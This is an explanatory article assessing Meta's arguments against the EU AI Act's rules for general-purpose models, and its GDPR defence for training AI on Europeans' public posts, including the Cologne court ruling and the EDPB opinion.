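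Meta was within its rights to refuse to sign the Code, but it still has to obey the Act and must find its own way of proving that it does. The Commission replied that the Code would be the benchmark for showing compliance (MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025) and that companies outside it might face closer scrutiny (ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*). Ania Helseth of Meta's Brussels policy team was gentler than Kaplan when she discussed the Code on a podcast from the law firm Hogan Lovells. She called the Act "a little bit outdated" because the technology had moved so fast.

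### The case for deleting the rules on models

On 14 October, Meta (2025) made a detailed submission on the Digital Omnibus to the European Commission. It asked the EU to pause the whole Act, remove the rules on general-purpose models, loosen those on high-risk uses and cut the number of national authorities. Some countries had more than ten such authorities.

Meta's best argument is about procedure. The Commission assessed the Act's likely costs in 2021, and the Parliament added the rules on models two years later. Nobody had estimated what those rules would cost or checked whether developers could follow them. Meta added that the rules depend on standard methods for testing models, and that these methods do not exist yet.

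In the submission, Meta also criticized the 10^25 threshold. Counts of operations are uncertain because training runs use different kinds of chips at different levels of numerical precision, and the Commission's own guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. Logging every operation could cost millions of euros. Meta cited DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and Stanford's S1 as systems that reason about as well as the leading models with far less computation. If a model that uses little computation can be as dangerous as one that uses much more, the amount of computation is a poor measure of risk.

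The complaint about measurement makes little difference to Meta's own largest model, because reducing the Llama estimate by 30% still leaves 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold. The argument from efficient models is better, but part of it concerns the operations used to run a model, while the Act counts those used to train one. S1 is also a weak example, because the Stanford team started from an existing model that someone else had paid to train.

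More importantly, if efficient models can be dangerous, the threshold covers too few models. That is a reason to add other tests rather than to have no rules for models, and the Act already lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

Meta also wrote that the systemic risks behind the rules "have not materialised". The rules are meant to prevent rare and severe harms, and a few years without one is weak evidence about how likely they are. The same record would be a strong point against a rule meant to reduce a common harm.

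In a reply to another Commission consultation on 11 March, Meta (2026) called further regulatory complexity "strategic self-harm". It said that Europe's share of the market value of technology, media and telecoms companies had fallen from 30% in 2000 to 7%, and that the EU produced three notable AI models in 2024, compared with 40 in the United States. The decline is serious, but the AI Act can't have caused most of it, because its rules on models only began to apply in August 2025. Meta had better evidence about the high-risk rules, which required companies to meet technical standards that were still unfinished.

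Two weeks later Reinisch opened Meta's AI symposium in Brussels. His speech, which Meta published as *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?*, never mentions the AI Act. He said that Europe faced a "relevance crisis" and that efforts to simplify its rules were "not yet ambitious enough", and he asked what anyone could expect when the people reforming the rules had just finished writing them. His one detailed example was a requirement for replaceable batteries, which he said did not suit Meta's AI glasses. Before an audience that included the Parliament's president, Meta was more diplomatic than in its written submissions, but it dropped none of its demands.

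### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Meta has won a delay to the part of the Act that matters less to it. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and influencing elections now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission's proposal tied the start to progress on standards and guidelines, with those two dates as the latest possible start. The Commission thereby largely accepted Meta's complaint about unfinished standards.

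The complaint about duplication also won support in the negotiations. The Parliament wanted AI in products already covered by EU safety laws to be checked mainly under those laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the digital omnibus on AI* (2026). That would help makers of machinery or medical devices more than Meta. Meta had dismissed the package in March as a limited set of amendments that put off the problem without solving it.

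The rules on general-purpose models remain in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be roughly $5 billion. In July Meta did agree to sign the separate, voluntary code on labelling AI content (Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

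It is unclear whether Meta still needs the open-source exemption for its newest models. The AI glasses it launched in June 2026 run on a model called Muse Spark, according to Blasting News' *Meta presenta i suoi occhiali intelligenti con AI potenziata da Muse Spark* (2026). If Meta keeps that model on its own servers, the argument over Llama's licence doesn't apply to it. Meta would have to meet all the duties for general-purpose models, and it could no longer object that it has no control over a model after release.

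## How has Meta defended training AI on European users' posts?

Meta argues that its AI models need Europeans' public posts to understand European languages and cultures, and that users can opt out. It relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis under the GDPR that does not require consent. Meta planned to start training in June 2024, paused when regulators objected, and began on 27 May 2025. The Irish regulator did not forbid the training and a German court refused to stop it, but no court is known to have made a final ruling on whether the training is lawful.

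Pancini has made no known public statement on the subject. Fratta (2024), writing as a director in Meta's privacy policy team, made the company's fullest case that June in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), which announced the restart that April, is unsigned.

### Meta's case for using the posts

Fratta wrote that models trained without Europeans' public posts would not accurately understand regional languages, cultures or trending topics. The April post added dialects, local knowledge, and each country's humour and sarcasm to this list. The argument is plausible, since people write more slang on Instagram than in encyclopaedias. But neither post compares a model trained on the European data with one trained without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

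Meta also stressed that adults had chosen to make these posts, comments and photos public, and that it would not use private messages with friends and family. This makes the use less intrusive, but Meta still needs a legal basis because public posts are personal data under the GDPR. By April 2025 the plan also covered people's questions to Meta AI, the company's chat assistant, though these are not public posts.

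In both posts, Meta pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. This shows that the practice is common but doesn't show that it is lawful. The German court later gave the argument no weight, reasoning that an industry's "possibly abusive" practices do not determine what users can reasonably expect.

Meta's offer to let people object was more substantial. Fratta said the company had sent more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May 2024, each with a link to an objection form, and would honour every European objection. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds to keep using the data, so Meta offered more than the legal minimum.

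### Why Meta paused in June 2024

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about the plan in March 2024. The DPC is Meta's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

On 6 June the Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to 11 national data protection authorities, according to the timeline in CR-online (2025). The group argued that Meta had no interest that outweighed those of its users, that "artificial intelligence technology" was too vague a purpose, and that Meta used misleading designs to discourage users from objecting. The charge of vagueness had some basis. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*, the policy let Meta use posts to develop AI for its own products and for third parties, so users could not tell who would end up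 using that AI.

Meta announced the pause on 14 June, after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked for a delay on behalf of the European authorities. In an update to the post, Fratta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and complained that the authorities had known of the plan since March. The DPC says in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) that it had found several problems and raised them with Meta. It is hard to tell how much noyb's complaints contributed to the pause, which left the legal question open.

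### What Meta kept from Europe

In June 2024, Meta AI was available to people in the United States and 13 other countries, but not to Europeans, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Fratta wrote that Meta could not launch the assistant in Europe for the moment because, without local information, it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

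Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before the company began training on European posts, so it did not need the data to launch. Meta may still be right that the assistant was worse without the data, and it described the March launch as only a first step.

Meta also withheld some models from the EU, although no regulator had ordered it to. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence that September barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the vision models, but Europeans could use products that others had built with them.

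On 19 September 2024, Meta and other companies, including Spotify and Ericsson, published an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. The signatories blamed data protection authorities for creating uncertainty about which data companies could train on, and warned that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models. They asked for quick, consistent decisions that would allow training on European data. This was a request for permission as well as certainty, since a quick, consistent ban would also have provided certainty. Two weeks earlier, the DPC had already taken a step towards certainty by asking the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common position.

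### What the EDPB decided

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, accepts that a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model. It explains how regulators should apply the test but leaves them to judge each case.

The EDPB also said that if an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, regulators may have to consider whether its later use is unlawful too. The earlier breach should not affect later use if the developer has made the model truly anonymous. This gave Meta some reason to be cautious about releasing models in Europe, since a mistake in training could cause legal problems long afterwards.

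In its April 2025 post, Meta wrote that the EDPB's opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations", which overstates the opinion. The EDPB did not assess Meta's plan, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes the opinion as general criteria. Meta also changed the plan afterwards, making the objection form easier to use, giving people longer notice, and updating its measures for removing identifying details and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model. The DPC called these changes significant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original plan was good enough.

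### An old photo with a friend in it

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 12 May 2025 to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. Its judgment is the most detailed application of the legitimate-interests test to Meta's plan.

Suppose Anna, an adult, posted a public photo on Instagram in 2016. It shows her with her friend Ben, who has never had an account, and she wrote in the caption that he was home after an operation.

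Meta first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chat assistant as an example. The Cologne court accepted Meta's description of an assistant that answers questions, helps plan holidays, drafts text and takes regional customs into account. Meta's mainly commercial motive did not matter.

The use of the data must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work as well. Anna's photo on its own makes almost no difference to a model. The consumer organisation argued that Meta had to justify every item and could instead use anonymised data, artificial data or only people's conversations with Meta AI. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and would not set a requirement that no developer could meet. But this was an urgent case, so Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. A full trial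 could examine more closely how much personal data the models need.

Finally, Anna and Ben's interests must not outweigh Meta's. Whether they do depends mainly on what the two could reasonably expect and how the training affects them.

Anna could not have expected in 2016 that Meta would use her photo to train a generative model. The court thought users could expect this only for posts made since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who took part in the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025. The court still sided with Meta on older posts like hers, because the photo was already public and she could object or make it private.

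Ben is in a worse position because he did not publish the photo and can't change Anna's settings. The court acknowledged that people like him can't prevent the use if the account holder does nothing, but it allowed the training because it considered the harm small. A detail that appears once in a huge dataset is unlikely to reappear in a model's answers, and Meta had said it would filter out information such as names and phone numbers.

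The caption also raises a problem under Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans the use of health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, so it would cover a post by Anna about her own health but not one about Ben's. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in another case involving Meta, that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the company collects the data together and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest.

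The Cologne judges nevertheless held that, in untargeted AI training, the ban takes effect only when someone like Ben asks Meta to remove his data. They drew on a 2019 ruling about search engines and argued that a literal reading of Article 9 would make training on mass data impossible in Europe. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but Meta can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. Ben also has to find out about the photo before he can ask. The judges said that this point might have to go to the Court of Justice in a full case.

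### Where an opt-out helps

| Situation | What an objection achieves |
|---|---|
| Anna objects before training | Meta leaves out her public posts, including the photo of Ben |
| Anna objects after training | Meta leaves her posts out of later rounds, but the existing model has already learned from them |
| Anna does nothing and Ben objects | Ben depends on Meta finding him in her post |
| Another user has posted a photo of Anna | Anna's own objection does not remove that user's post |
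| A school has posted the photo on its public page | The school can't object, but it can make the post private |

Meta accepts objections to AI training from people without accounts, according to *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, but it is difficult to match such an objection to a photo on someone else's account. A late objection also does not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

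At the hearing, Meta said it would not use removed data in future training, and the court expected the information to fade from later models. This does little to help someone whose medical history a model has already memorised, though it may be reasonable for less sensitive data such as a holiday photo.

An opt-out also depends on people noticing it. *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025), an official Icelandic notice on Ísland.is, warned that anyone who wanted to object had to act quickly, and that the training would cover existing content as well as new posts. Users had about six weeks to object, which the court thought was enough, though it accepted that ordinary users can hardly judge the technical questions behind the choice.

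### Could Meta have asked for consent?

noyb's answer to Meta was that it should have asked people to opt in. Meta had the means to do so. It could have used the two billion messages that carried a link to the objection form to ask for permission instead, and trained only on the posts of those who agreed.

Meta's two posts do not explain why asking users to opt in would have failed. Fratta wrote only that legitimate interests was the "most appropriate balance" for processing public data at the scale that training needs. An opt-in would probably have failed because most people ignore messages about data use, and Meta can use their posts only if silence counts as permission. Requiring consent would therefore have given Meta much less data, perhaps from an unrepresentative group of users.

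Meta's choice is not unlawful just because it could have asked for consent, since the GDPR does not rank one legal basis above another. But the option of consent bears on whether the processing is necessary, because Meta would not need everyone's posts if those of willing users were enough to teach a model Danish humour or Bavarian dialect. Nobody has published the comparison that would settle this. Noyb's proposal also does not overcome a limit of consent, which is that Anna could agree for herself but not for Ben.

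### What the regulators and courts left open

The DPC allowed the training to go ahead without approving it. On 21 May 2025 it asked Meta for a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards were working, and said it would keep monitoring the objection forms. The report is not known to have been published.

Hamburg's commissioner came closer to intervening. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), press reports suggested that the commissioner wanted to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months. The office dropped the idea after the Cologne ruling and the DPC's decision not to intervene.

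The Cologne case covered only public posts, so the court did not rule on people's conversations with Meta AI. The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. It held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set does not count as combining them, because Meta does not link the same person's data from both. Some German legal scholars disagree, and the judges could not consult the Commission or the Court of Justice because the case was urgent.

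The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the dismissal convincing but notes that the court applied the standards for an injunction. Nobody can appeal the decision, according to the German market page *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, though the consumer organisation was considering a full case. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein, whose decision PPC Land (2025) translated, rejected another request to stop the training. The court found that the case was not urgent, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

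### The dispute in late 2026

noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025 and said it was considering a class action. It launched its first collective redress project that year, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, but is not known to have brought such a case over Meta's AI training.

In a newer case, which concerns copyright, Norwegian media companies are suing Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI (Euronews, *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI*, October 2026). Meta can't defend itself there by citing legitimate interests, because a legal basis for using personal data does not give a company the right to copy protected articles.

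In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, provided they still pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. This would mostly confirm what the EDPB had already accepted. A second change, which would matter more to Meta, would let sensitive data stay in a training set if the developer had tried to keep it out and could not remove it without disproportionate effort. That could legalise the use of Ben's caption, the point on which the Cologne judgment is most open to challenge. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026 and is not known to have become law by early December.

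Meta raised the Digital Omnibus at its April 2026 meeting with Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor. According to the EDPS minutes, Meta welcomed the package and supported further simplification, and Wiewiórowski responded by citing the joint opinion his office and the EDPB had issued on 10 February. The minutes do not mention training on users' posts. Wiewiórowski does not regulate Meta, but he advises the EU on new data protection laws, so Meta had good reason to seek his support for the reform.
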